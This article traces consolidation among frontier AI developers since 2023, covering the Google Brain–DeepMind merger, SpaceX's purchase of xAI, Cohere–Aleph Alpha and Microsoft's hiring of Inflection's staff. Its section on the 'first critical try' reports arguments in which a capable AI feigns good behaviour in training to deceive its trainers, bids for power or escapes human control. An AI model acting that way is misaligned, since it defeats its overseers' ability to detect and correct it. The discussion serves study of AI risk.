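# Consolidation among frontier AI developers since 2023: mergers, acqui-hires, exits and new entrants

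## What a frontier attempt is and why the number of them matters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model close to the most capable of its time. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains its own frontier models from scratch, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do. A firm that adapts or resells another developer's model is not a frontier developer.

Between 2023 and 2025, several frontier AI developers merged, lost their leading staff to larger companies or stopped training frontier models. No law or treaty required these changes. Other organisations began training models at or near the frontier in the same years. The net effect on the number of developers matters for industrial economics and also for safety, because some people who expect very powerful AI to be dangerous think the danger grows with the number of separate attempts to build it.

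### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Its abilities come from training rather than from instructions written by people. Developers feed the network examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong.

Staff first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form the network can use. The model then goes through pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands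 of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

Later training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant among what models learn from reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of the gains made since January 2025 to this later training and to letting models compute for longer when they answer. The distinction between developers that train a model from the start and those that improve somebody else's base model is therefore less sharp than it was in 2023.

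A frontier attempt requires chips, people who know how to use them, and the money for both. Epoch AI, a research group, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with OpenAI perhaps narrowly ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity. Many developers rent their chips, so a newcomer with enough money can start without building a data centre.

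The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs far more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some developers have much smaller budgets. Company filings compiled by Epoch AI show that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $314 million in total in the first nine months of 2025 and $312 million in the first six, respectively. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in total that year, based on press reports.

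AI developers spend most of their research computing money on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of the models it released. The rest included spending on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final training accounted for about 12 per cent of research computing spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax.

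A follower who can see which ideas succeeded should be able to skip much of that exploration and enter more cheaply than the leader did. The evidence for this is thin, since MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu had only three companies to compare. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheap, but because it requires a stronger model, it cannot by itself move the frontier. A developer with few chips can instead try to invent cheaper methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has invented several. But testing whether a new method still works at large scale takes a lot of computing, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out.

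All this makes experienced staff unusually valuable, because they know which experiments failed, and much of that knowledge is never published. A larger company may therefore be more interested in hiring a start-up's researchers than in buying the start-up.

### The first critical try

The argument that gives the number of attempts its importance concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave the argument its best-known form. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.)

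Engineers normally learn from failure by finding out why something broke and fixing it in the next version. AI developers do the same when they run a model, notice that it misbehaves and train the fault out. This method only works if someone is able to correct the fault. Yudkowsky argues that above some level of capability an unaligned system could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. He calls the first time anyone operates a system at that level the "first critical try", and alignment has to work on that try.

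Developers can study weaker systems first, but Yudkowsky argues that some faults may appear only in strong ones. For example, a system must be fairly capable to think of behaving well during training in order to deceive its trainers, so a clean record among weaker systems would be little evidence that stronger ones won't do this. He thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

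Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because chips are widespread and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. On this view, if the leader holds back, or builds only something weak and safe, it gains a little time before another developer builds something dangerous.

Another claim, which does not depend on Yudkowsky's timetable, is that each additional developer adds attempts, and each critical attempt could produce an unsafe system. If one unsafe system is enough for catastrophe, and earlier safe systems cannot contain it, then more attempts mean more danger. How much more depends on the chance that each attempt fails and on whether different developers would fail for the same reasons. Racing is a separate concern, because rivals in a hurry may cut corners and make each attempt more dangerous.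 Extra attempts would add risk even if every developer took its time.

Several steps here are open to dispute. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) observes that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since a drinker who swallows a deadly poison learns nothing from it. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. The finality of failure therefore doesn't make an attempt alarming unless there is also some reason to expect failure. Carlsmith adds that people would still learn from failures short of catastrophe, such as catching an AI system in an unsuccessful bid for power. He also notes that engineers have got hard things right the first time, including the moon landing, by practising where less was at stake. Much of the disagreement is about whether practice on weaker AI systems resembles a critical try closely enough.

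Carlsmith also questions whether the simplest kind of critical try, in which a single AI system could overpower humanity if it tried, has to happen. The rest of the world, partly with the help of other AI systems, might stay strong enough that no single system ever reaches that position. It would be harder to rule out a group of AI systems that could overpower humanity together. If safety came to depend on AI systems keeping one another in check, having several developers might help, so a fall in their number would not necessarily make AI safer.

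Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, restated the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critical review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged the book's central thesis unproven because the book could not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first two uncertainties also apply to the urn argument. If most draws are safe, or if the world can contain an unsafe one, the number of draws matters much less.

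### Companies, attempts, training runs and critical attempts

Talk of "how many labs there are" tends to run together four different things.

A company is a legal entity. It may have no frontier programme at all, or it may have more than one.

A frontier attempt is a programme to train a frontier model under its own leaders, who decide what to train, when, and with what precautions. A company with two research groups, each training large models under its own leadership, is making two attempts. If it merges the groups, the number of attempts falls by one but the number of companies stays the same. Sometimes one company buys another and leaves its research leadership alone, which reduces the number of independent companies but not the number of attempts.

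A training run is a single execution of the training process, and every attempt contains many. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Those 13 models and the experiments that led up to them count as one attempt because they belong to one developer's continuing programme.

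A critical attempt is an attempt to build a system so capable that a failure to keep it safe could not be corrected. The urn argument is about these attempts, and nobody knows how to count them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas. Developers have since released considerably stronger models. Carlsmith warns that people may not know when the first critical attempt is under way, and that others may follow it.

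Frontier attempts can be counted, and they serve as a proxy for critical attempts on the assumption that the developers training the most capable models now are the most likely to make a critical attempt later. The proxy can overcount, because a developer that never reaches the critical level still counts as one attempt. It can also undercount, because a developer that passes that level and then trains ten more models still counts as one, though each new model may be another critical attempt. Halving the number of developers would not halve the number of critical attempts if the remaining developers trained twice as many models.

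### How to keep the count

The bookkeeping is simple:

*attempts at the end of a period = attempts at the start − attempts merged or abandoned + attempts begun*

An attempt can disappear in three ways. It can merge with another, so that one leadership directs what were two programmes. It can lose its people in a licence-and-hire deal, in which a larger company hires a start-up's key staff and pays to license its technology without buying the start-up. Or its developer can decide to stop training frontier models, which is an exit even if the company survives.

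An attempt can also continue under a new owner. That changes who profits from it and who controls it, but not the number of attempts.

Suppose there are ten attempts in January. During the year, two of them merge, a third ends after a larger company hires its researchers, and the developer of a fourth stops frontier training. Each of these events reduces the count by one. A fifth attempt is sold but continues, which leaves the count unchanged, and two new attempts begin, so there are nine in December.

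Licence-and-hire deals need the most care to count. If the start-up keeps training frontier models with its remaining staff, the deal doesn't reduce the count. If the start-up stops, the count falls by one, but it recovers if the researchers who left start a new programme at the company that hired them. How to count a deal therefore depends on what both companies do afterwards, sometimes a year or more later.

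Counting new entrants also requires deciding how close to the frontier a developer must be to qualify. One possible test is the amount of computation used in its training runs, and a stricter test gives a smaller total.

The questions for the years since 2023 are whether the number of frontier attempts has fallen and whether new entrants have made up for the attempts that disappeared.

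## Mergers that joined two AI developers or changed a developer's owner

In April 2023 Google put its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under one leadership. This reduced the number of frontier efforts from two to one but not the number of independent companies, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, already owned both groups. Two mergers in 2026 were between separate companies, and neither reduced the number of frontier efforts. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's xAI, which continued to train frontier models. The Canadian developer Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that had already stopped competing at the frontier.

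### Two groups inside Google

Google Brain was a team within Google Research, the division that invented the transformer, the network design behind current chatbots. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014. It had become famous for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products.

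By early 2023 Brain and DeepMind had both trained large language models, including PaLM at Brain and Chinchilla at DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *How Google's Gemini AI model got its name*. DeepMind had also built Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. Jeff Dean, who led Brain, was helping to direct PaLM and its successor, PaLM 2, while Oriol Vinyals led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind.

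The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made this arrangement look expensive. Google's own chatbot, Bard, failed to keep up. According to a report in The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *Gemini*, Brain and DeepMind each wanted to build a competitor to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and each project would have needed an enormous amount of computing power. A person familiar with the situation said the groups had "little choice but to work together". They began a joint project using tens of thousands of Google's own AI chips, and Dean wrote some of the code.

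Dean later described the decision in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He had argued in a half-page memo that Google was splitting its best ideas and its computing power among teams that weren't really collaborating. The project's name, Gemini, is Latin for "twins" and refers to the two groups. Vinyals dated the project's start to early 2023, so work on the joint model began before the merger.

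### What Google announced in April 2023

On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced that Google Research's Brain team and DeepMind would become a single unit called Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told employees that Hassabis would be the unit's chief executive and lead development of Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, reporting to Pichai. He was to lead the most important technical projects, starting with a series of models that handle images and other material as well as text. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. The rest of Google Research continued under James Manyika, working on subjects such as algorithms, privacy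 and quantum computing.

Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, added that a new Scientific Board would oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher, would lead the board, and its members would come from across the merged organisations. Brain and DeepMind had each set their own research direction before the merger, but now shared one chief executive and one board to set it.

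The declared purpose of combining the teams was to develop AI faster. Pichai wrote that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis also wanted closer collaboration and simpler decisions. Both promised to develop AI safely and responsibly, but neither explained how combining the teams would make the resulting systems safer.

Google had begun integrating DeepMind more closely before the announcement. In February 2023 Alphabet said it would start counting DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of under "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate effect on its main business.

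A year after the merger, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the teams still building models in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, to bring all compute-intensive model building together. Google Research's Responsible AI teams also moved, to be closer to the people training the models. Pichai did not indicate that the remaining Google Research teams had been training a rival to Gemini, so the 2024 reorganisation is better counted as the completion of the merger than as the loss of a separate effort to build a frontier model.

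### Whether the merger removed a frontier attempt

Google Brain and DeepMind had separate leaders and trained separate large models in 2022. By May 2023 they had one leadership and one main project, so by a simple count the merger left one fewer AI developer.

It is harder to say whether both attempts would have survived without a merger. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an interview in which Hassabis said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects. The Information's source said the same in 2023, before there was a merger to justify. If they are right, matching GPT-4 already required too much compute for both programmes to continue. In that case, Google ended the separate attempts when it decided to train Gemini jointly, some weeks or months before it created the new unit, and the merger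 mainly determined what happened to the staff.

One reason to discount this is that the merger left Hassabis in charge, so he could be expected to see it as necessary. Another is that "enough" computing meant enough to compete with OpenAI. Google could have run two smaller programmes that trailed OpenAI by a year, and a generous count of frontier developers would include both.

The shortage of computing power was also temporary. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had many times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as the first Gemini project reportedly used. If Google had kept two leaderships through the shortage, it would probably have enough computing power for two frontier attempts now. The merger may therefore have had little effect on the number of attempts in 2023 but a larger effect since.

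### Whether it made Gemini faster

Pichai wrote in 2024 that merging Brain and DeepMind had "helped accelerate" the Gemini models. He ordered the merger, so he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe how fast the two labs would have moved separately. Gemini's release record is only a rough test of his claim.

The Information's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI* described the merging teams as having different cultures and code. It reported that hundreds of people were trying to release Gemini in the autumn of 2023 while settling disagreements over matters such as remote work. Dean recalled that collaboration was difficult because the large teams in London and California were eight hours apart.

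Google unveiled Gemini in December 2023, eight months after the merger and nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). The largest version, Gemini Ultra, was only slightly ahead of GPT-4 on many benchmarks, so Google had roughly caught up with where OpenAI had been in March. Google did not plan to release Ultra until early 2024.

Google took nearly two more years to get ahead. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, won immediate praise for its reasoning and coding, according to Fortune (2025). Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the model outperformed all its rivals and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency.

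CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that Google soon fell behind again after Anthropic and OpenAI released updates. In May 2026 Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, then missed that date and others. The head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that by August, Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers. Google has since released Gemini 4, which is again among the strongest public models.

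This record fits the idea that pooling helped Google catch up. This is plausible because two groups working separately on the same questions will repeat many of each other's experiments. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini until he moved to OpenAI in June 2026, said in the interview with Dean that one unified team was much better than five small ones. But Google was also adding chips during these years, and its co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of retirement to work on AI. It is impossible to tell from the releases how much the merger helped compared with these other changes.

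The delays of 2026 suggest that when a company has only one frontier programme, a wrong priority holds back all its frontier work. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding ability. One of them dated many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A second group with its own leaders might have set different priorities, though it might also have set the same ones, since both groups would have answered to Pichai.

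The merged unit remained Google's only frontier AI effort, but it later lost some of its founding leaders. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean left Google. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Pichai, but nobody succeeded Hassabis as chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that this drew DeepMind further into Google. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

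A merger made for speed has mixed effects for people who worry about the number of frontier AI programmes. Google gave up one programme to bring the other to the frontier sooner. If that worked, one fewer programme could produce an unsafe system, but there is also less time to work out how to make such systems safe.

### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

xAI changed owners but continued its attempt to build frontier models. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 and merged it with the social network X in March 2025. On 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, announced that it was acquiring the combined business. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported valuations of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. According to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*, investors would receive 0.1433 SpaceX shares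 for each xAI share, and some xAI executives could instead take $75.46 per share in cash.

Musk presented the deal as part of a plan to run advanced AI models in data centres on satellites. Nolan (2026) noted in *X-odus* that some sceptics saw the deal more simply, as a way for SpaceX to supply the large sums xAI needed for chips, electricity and buildings.

The accounts SpaceX published before going public show the need for money. xAI and X together had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.36 billion in 2025, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a summary of the filing. They also accounted for $12.7 billion of the combined company's $20.7 billion in capital spending that year, more than its rocket and satellite internet businesses combined.

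Spending then accelerated. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that in the first quarter of 2026, AI took $7.72 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending, more than twice the quarterly average for 2025. The company's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion over the same three months. SpaceX announced the purchase partway through the quarter, and companies order chips and data centres well in advance, so xAI had probably planned some of the increase already, though it is doubtful that xAI could have paid for it alone.

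SpaceX also sells some of this computing power to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with xAI's Grok. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than SpaceX's AI segment spent on capital investment in 2025.

Two xAI founders, Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced their departures on 9 and 10 February, about a week after the purchase. That left six of the original twelve founders. Four others had left between mid-2024 and January 2026, so the merger can't explain most of the losses. The reasons for the departures were unclear, though there were reports of tension inside xAI over technical demands and the pace of product development.

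xAI continued to develop models after losing half its founders. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the two models tied for first place on an Artificial Analysis index of how well models use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. One index doesn't make Grok the best model overall, but the result put xAI near the frontier six months after the sale. xAI had released Grok 4.7 by late October.

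Development of Grok 4.8 has gone less smoothly. In mid-September, Musk said the 2.5-trillion-parameter model would finish training that week, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). On 10 November, he said it had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning. Musk attributed the delay partly to xAI replacing its software for reinforcement learning and running models with new systems written in C and C++, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He described the model as a major departure from Grok 4.7 but was not impressed by its current state.

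The same day, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 would fall short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but predicted that Grok 5 could overtake it within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). That forecast deserves caution because Grok 4.8's schedule slipped. Still, xAI is training models from scratch, at great expense, under its founder. By the definition used here, the attempt continues, though there is no sign yet that the change of owner has made it faster.

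### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

On 24 April 2026, Toronto-based Cohere and Heidelberg-based Aleph Alpha announced a plan to merge. The German newspaper Handelsblatt estimated that the combined company was worth about $20 billion. Cohere's shareholders were to receive roughly 90 per cent of the company and Aleph Alpha's roughly 10 per cent, so The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* described the deal as in substance a purchase by Cohere.

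On Handelsblatt's figure, Aleph Alpha's 10% share would be worth about $2 billion, down from a valuation of around $3 billion in 2023. Cohere's share would be worth about $18 billion, up from roughly $7 billion in September 2025. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that Cohere had annual recurring revenue of $240 million, while Aleph Alpha had taken in less than €1 million in 2023.

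Much of the money comes from Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the supermarket chain Lidl and was already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. The group has committed €500 million (about $600 million) as lead investor in Cohere's next financing round, according to *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the announcement from its technology arm, Schwarz Digits. The merged company will also use the group's cloud service, STACKIT. Schwarz Group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips.

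Governments helped bring the companies together. Germany and Canada, both worried about depending on a few American suppliers, had signed a technology alliance earlier in the year. Their digital ministers attended the announcement in Berlin, and the German government is set to become a major early customer. In September, the Russian technology site ServerNews reported that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might invest a further $3 billion (*Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии*, 2026).

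Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a final agreement on 16 September 2026. Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the merged company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The Heidelberg office will concentrate on research, and Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer. The deal still needed regulators' approval at signing, according to Potter (2026) in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*.

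The deal did not combine two frontier developers, because only Cohere was still training large general-purpose models. Aleph Alpha had earlier turned to helping companies and governments use AI, regardless of who had built the underlying model. Scheer did say in the April announcement that Aleph Alpha develops "specialized large language models for Europe", but specialised models of this kind are not attempts at the frontier.

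Whether Cohere counts as a frontier developer is debatable. It trains a family of models called Command for businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own computers. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A strict test of closeness to the frontier would exclude Cohere and a looser one would include it, but the merger would not change the number of frontier developers in either case.

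The companies say that pooling engineers and computing power will "significantly accelerate" their development of frontier models, almost the words Pichai used in 2023. But the comparison with Google is weak because Aleph Alpha has no large training programme to contribute. If Cohere does speed up, the main cause will probably be new money and chips. The merger could even keep the number of attempts to build frontier models higher than it would otherwise be, because governments that want an alternative to American AI have a reason to support a developer that might not keep up on its own.

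The table puts the three mergers side by side, counting attempts by who directs the training.

| Merger | Attempts before | Attempts after | Computing power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | 2 | 1 | Google pooled what the two groups had used separately | Caught up with GPT-4 in about nine months; led briefly in late 2025; behind again by mid-2026, before Gemini 4 |
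| SpaceX and xAI, 2026 | 1 | 1 | AI investment rose sharply; SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic | No clear gain; Grok 4.8 ran late |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha, agreed 2026 | 1, or 0 on a strict test | 1, or 0 on a strict test | Schwarz Group to provide money and cloud computing | Too early to judge |

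## How Microsoft took on Inflection's staff, and what they built there

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a Californian start-up that trained its own large language models. Microsoft paid to license Inflection's technology but did not buy the company, which kept its name and its chatbot. Inflection then stopped training frontier models. Microsoft could not continue that work because its contract with OpenAI limited the models it could train. It started its own frontier programme only in late 2025, at first under the two people who had run Inflection.

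### Inflection before the deal

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, founded Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Suleyman became chief executive and Simonyan chief scientist. Most of the staff worked on what the company called personal AI, a chatbot meant to act as a companion, teacher and coach. They released it for free in May 2023 under the name Pi. The fullest public account of Inflection's last months under Suleyman and Simonyan is *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

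Inflection trained the models behind Pi itself. VentureBeat reports that the company had raised $1.525 billion and spent a large part of it on Pi. Inflection measured its last model before the deal, Inflection 2.5, at more than 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance on tests of general ability. GPT-4 was a year old by then but was still OpenAI's leading model, so Inflection counts as a frontier developer unless the term is defined strictly.

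The company also had a lot of computing power for a start-up. It worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it described as "one of the largest computing clusters in the world".

About 6 million people used Inflection's chatbot, Pi, each month, far fewer than used ChatGPT. In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by visits from the UK, with no more than 5 per cent of the total, and its share was not growing. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's future models.

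### The agreements, step by step

Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024. Microsoft's board received a presentation dated 12 March, and the announcement followed a week later. The CMA removed most of the sums from its published decision but explained what each agreement was for.

Microsoft first paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims against it for approaching and hiring the staff. The job offers and the other agreements all depended on this waiver. Without one, a company that loses its whole team to a larger rival might sue, and so might its investors.

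Microsoft then offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees. Each person decided separately, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. About 70 people, including Suleyman and Simonyan, ended their contracts with Inflection and signed new ones with Microsoft. A few stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.

The licence gave Microsoft a non-exclusive right to use Inflection's intellectual property as of the day of the agreement. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others. Microsoft said it needed the licence so its new employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. Engineers who have spent two years building a training system can hardly avoid drawing on that work when they build the next one.

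Two further agreements helped the company that remained. Microsoft raised the limit on the line of credit it had already given Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It also promised transition services, under which a team chosen from the people who had just left would help Inflection with engineering problems for a limited period, because the new staff did not know the systems they had inherited.

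Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. The CMA counted this as part of the deal's overall effect, though it withheld the details.

According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, or more than $9 million for each person who moved, although that sum also covered the licence and the waiver.

Other licence-and-hire deals work in broadly the same way. The buyer pays the company for a licence and hires most of the people who made its product, whereas in an ordinary takeover it would buy the shareholders' shares and receive the whole company, including its products, customers and debts. The company can pass some of the licence money on to shareholders who might otherwise have objected to losing the team. It continues to exist and keeps its old product. Microsoft argued that hiring Inflection's staff was ordinary recruitment, but the CMA treated it as a merger and then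 cleared it.

### Why Microsoft did not buy the company

Microsoft already had a chatbot, Copilot, and told the CMA that it had no use for a second one, for Pi's users or for another trademark. It said that buying Inflection outright would have brought no material benefits. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also pointed to other motives, which the CMA did not publish.

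The CMA's analysis helps explain why Microsoft hired the team and left the company behind. AI technology goes out of date quickly unless the people who understand it keep developing it, so Inflection's models would soon lose their value without the team. The team brought established projects and ways of working, so it could start on Microsoft's products immediately, while seventy people recruited separately would have needed months to reach that point.

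### What staff, investors and the company received

Microsoft made pay offers to the staff and gave them the chance to continue their work with far more funding. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, which was responsible for Copilot and the company's other consumer AI products. Simonyan became the division's chief scientist.

How the investors did is less clear. They were party to the waiver, so Microsoft needed their agreement and paid for it. According to VentureBeat, Inflection had less than the reported $650 million left two months after the deal. Some of the difference probably went to the investors. The entire $650 million would have covered only about 43 per cent of what Inflection had raised, so investors could have got all their money back only if it also had unspent cash or other assets to distribute. Microsoft had also invested in earlier funding rounds.

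Inflection kept Pi, its models and its remaining cash. Hoffman stayed involved and told VentureBeat that the company had enough money for 18 months. Sean White, who had led research and development at Mozilla, became chief executive on the day Microsoft announced the deal. By May 2024 White had a new management team but only about 12 people in all.

### Inflection leaves the frontier

White turned the company towards business customers. Inflection would adapt its models to each client's style and needs, for example for customer support, and offer them to firms that had to keep their data on their own computers. In August 2024 it limited how much free users could talk to Pi to save computing power for this work.

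In November 2024 White said that Inflection would no longer compete to build next-generation models. He explained why in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, an interview from about a year after the deal. Some developers were planning systems with 500,000 or a million chips, and Inflection was not going to join them. White called the race towards AGI a distraction for the company. Inflection was still producing models, some larger than its earlier ones, but it wanted them to be useful to particular businesses.

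This was an exit from frontier training. White probably announced it well after it happened, since a dozen people with no experience of the company's training systems could not have kept up with OpenAI in the summer of 2024.

### The limits in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Inflection's former staff could not freely resume frontier training at Microsoft, because Microsoft had accepted limits on its own research as part of its deal with OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI since 2019 and built its AI products on OpenAI's models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself. It also capped the total computation Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

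Microsoft still trained large models within these limits. Soon after the deal, The Information reported that it was preparing MAI-1, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). GPT-4 had more than a trillion. Two Microsoft employees said that MAI-1 was separate from Inflection's released models, though it might use some of the start-up's training data and technology.

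Microsoft unveiled a model with that name, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. It was trained on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*. At the time, Suleyman attributed the modest scale to skill in choosing the right data and not wasting computation. He did not describe the cap as a constraint until three months later, after the contract had changed. Both explanations could be true, but neither suggests that Microsoft was trying to build a frontier model.

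Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in autumn 2025, freeing Microsoft to pursue its own AGI research while continuing to work with OpenAI. On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team inside Microsoft AI. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person, and the team's stated goal was to build a "humanist" version that would always serve people.

Suleyman was to lead the team, with Simonyan as chief scientist. The team already included researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to become fully self-sufficient.

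### From MAI-Thinking-1 to MAI-Base-2

In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models for text, code, images and speech. The main text model, MAI-Thinking-1, was the company's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the text of Suleyman's speech at the launch, describes it as medium-sized. It scored 53 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult programming test, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model.

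Suleyman also said that Microsoft had not used distillation, which makes the model stronger evidence that the company could train one from scratch. But medium-sized models do not set the frontier, and in spring 2026 Suleyman had estimated that Microsoft was still a year or two away from producing frontier language models.

Microsoft was slowly reducing its reliance on OpenAI. *OpenAI називає GPT 5.6 «бажаною моделлю» для Microsoft Copilot 365* (Сизов, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Microsoft had begun replacing OpenAI's software with MAI models for some functions in Word and Excel to save money. The same week, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 would be the preferred model for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

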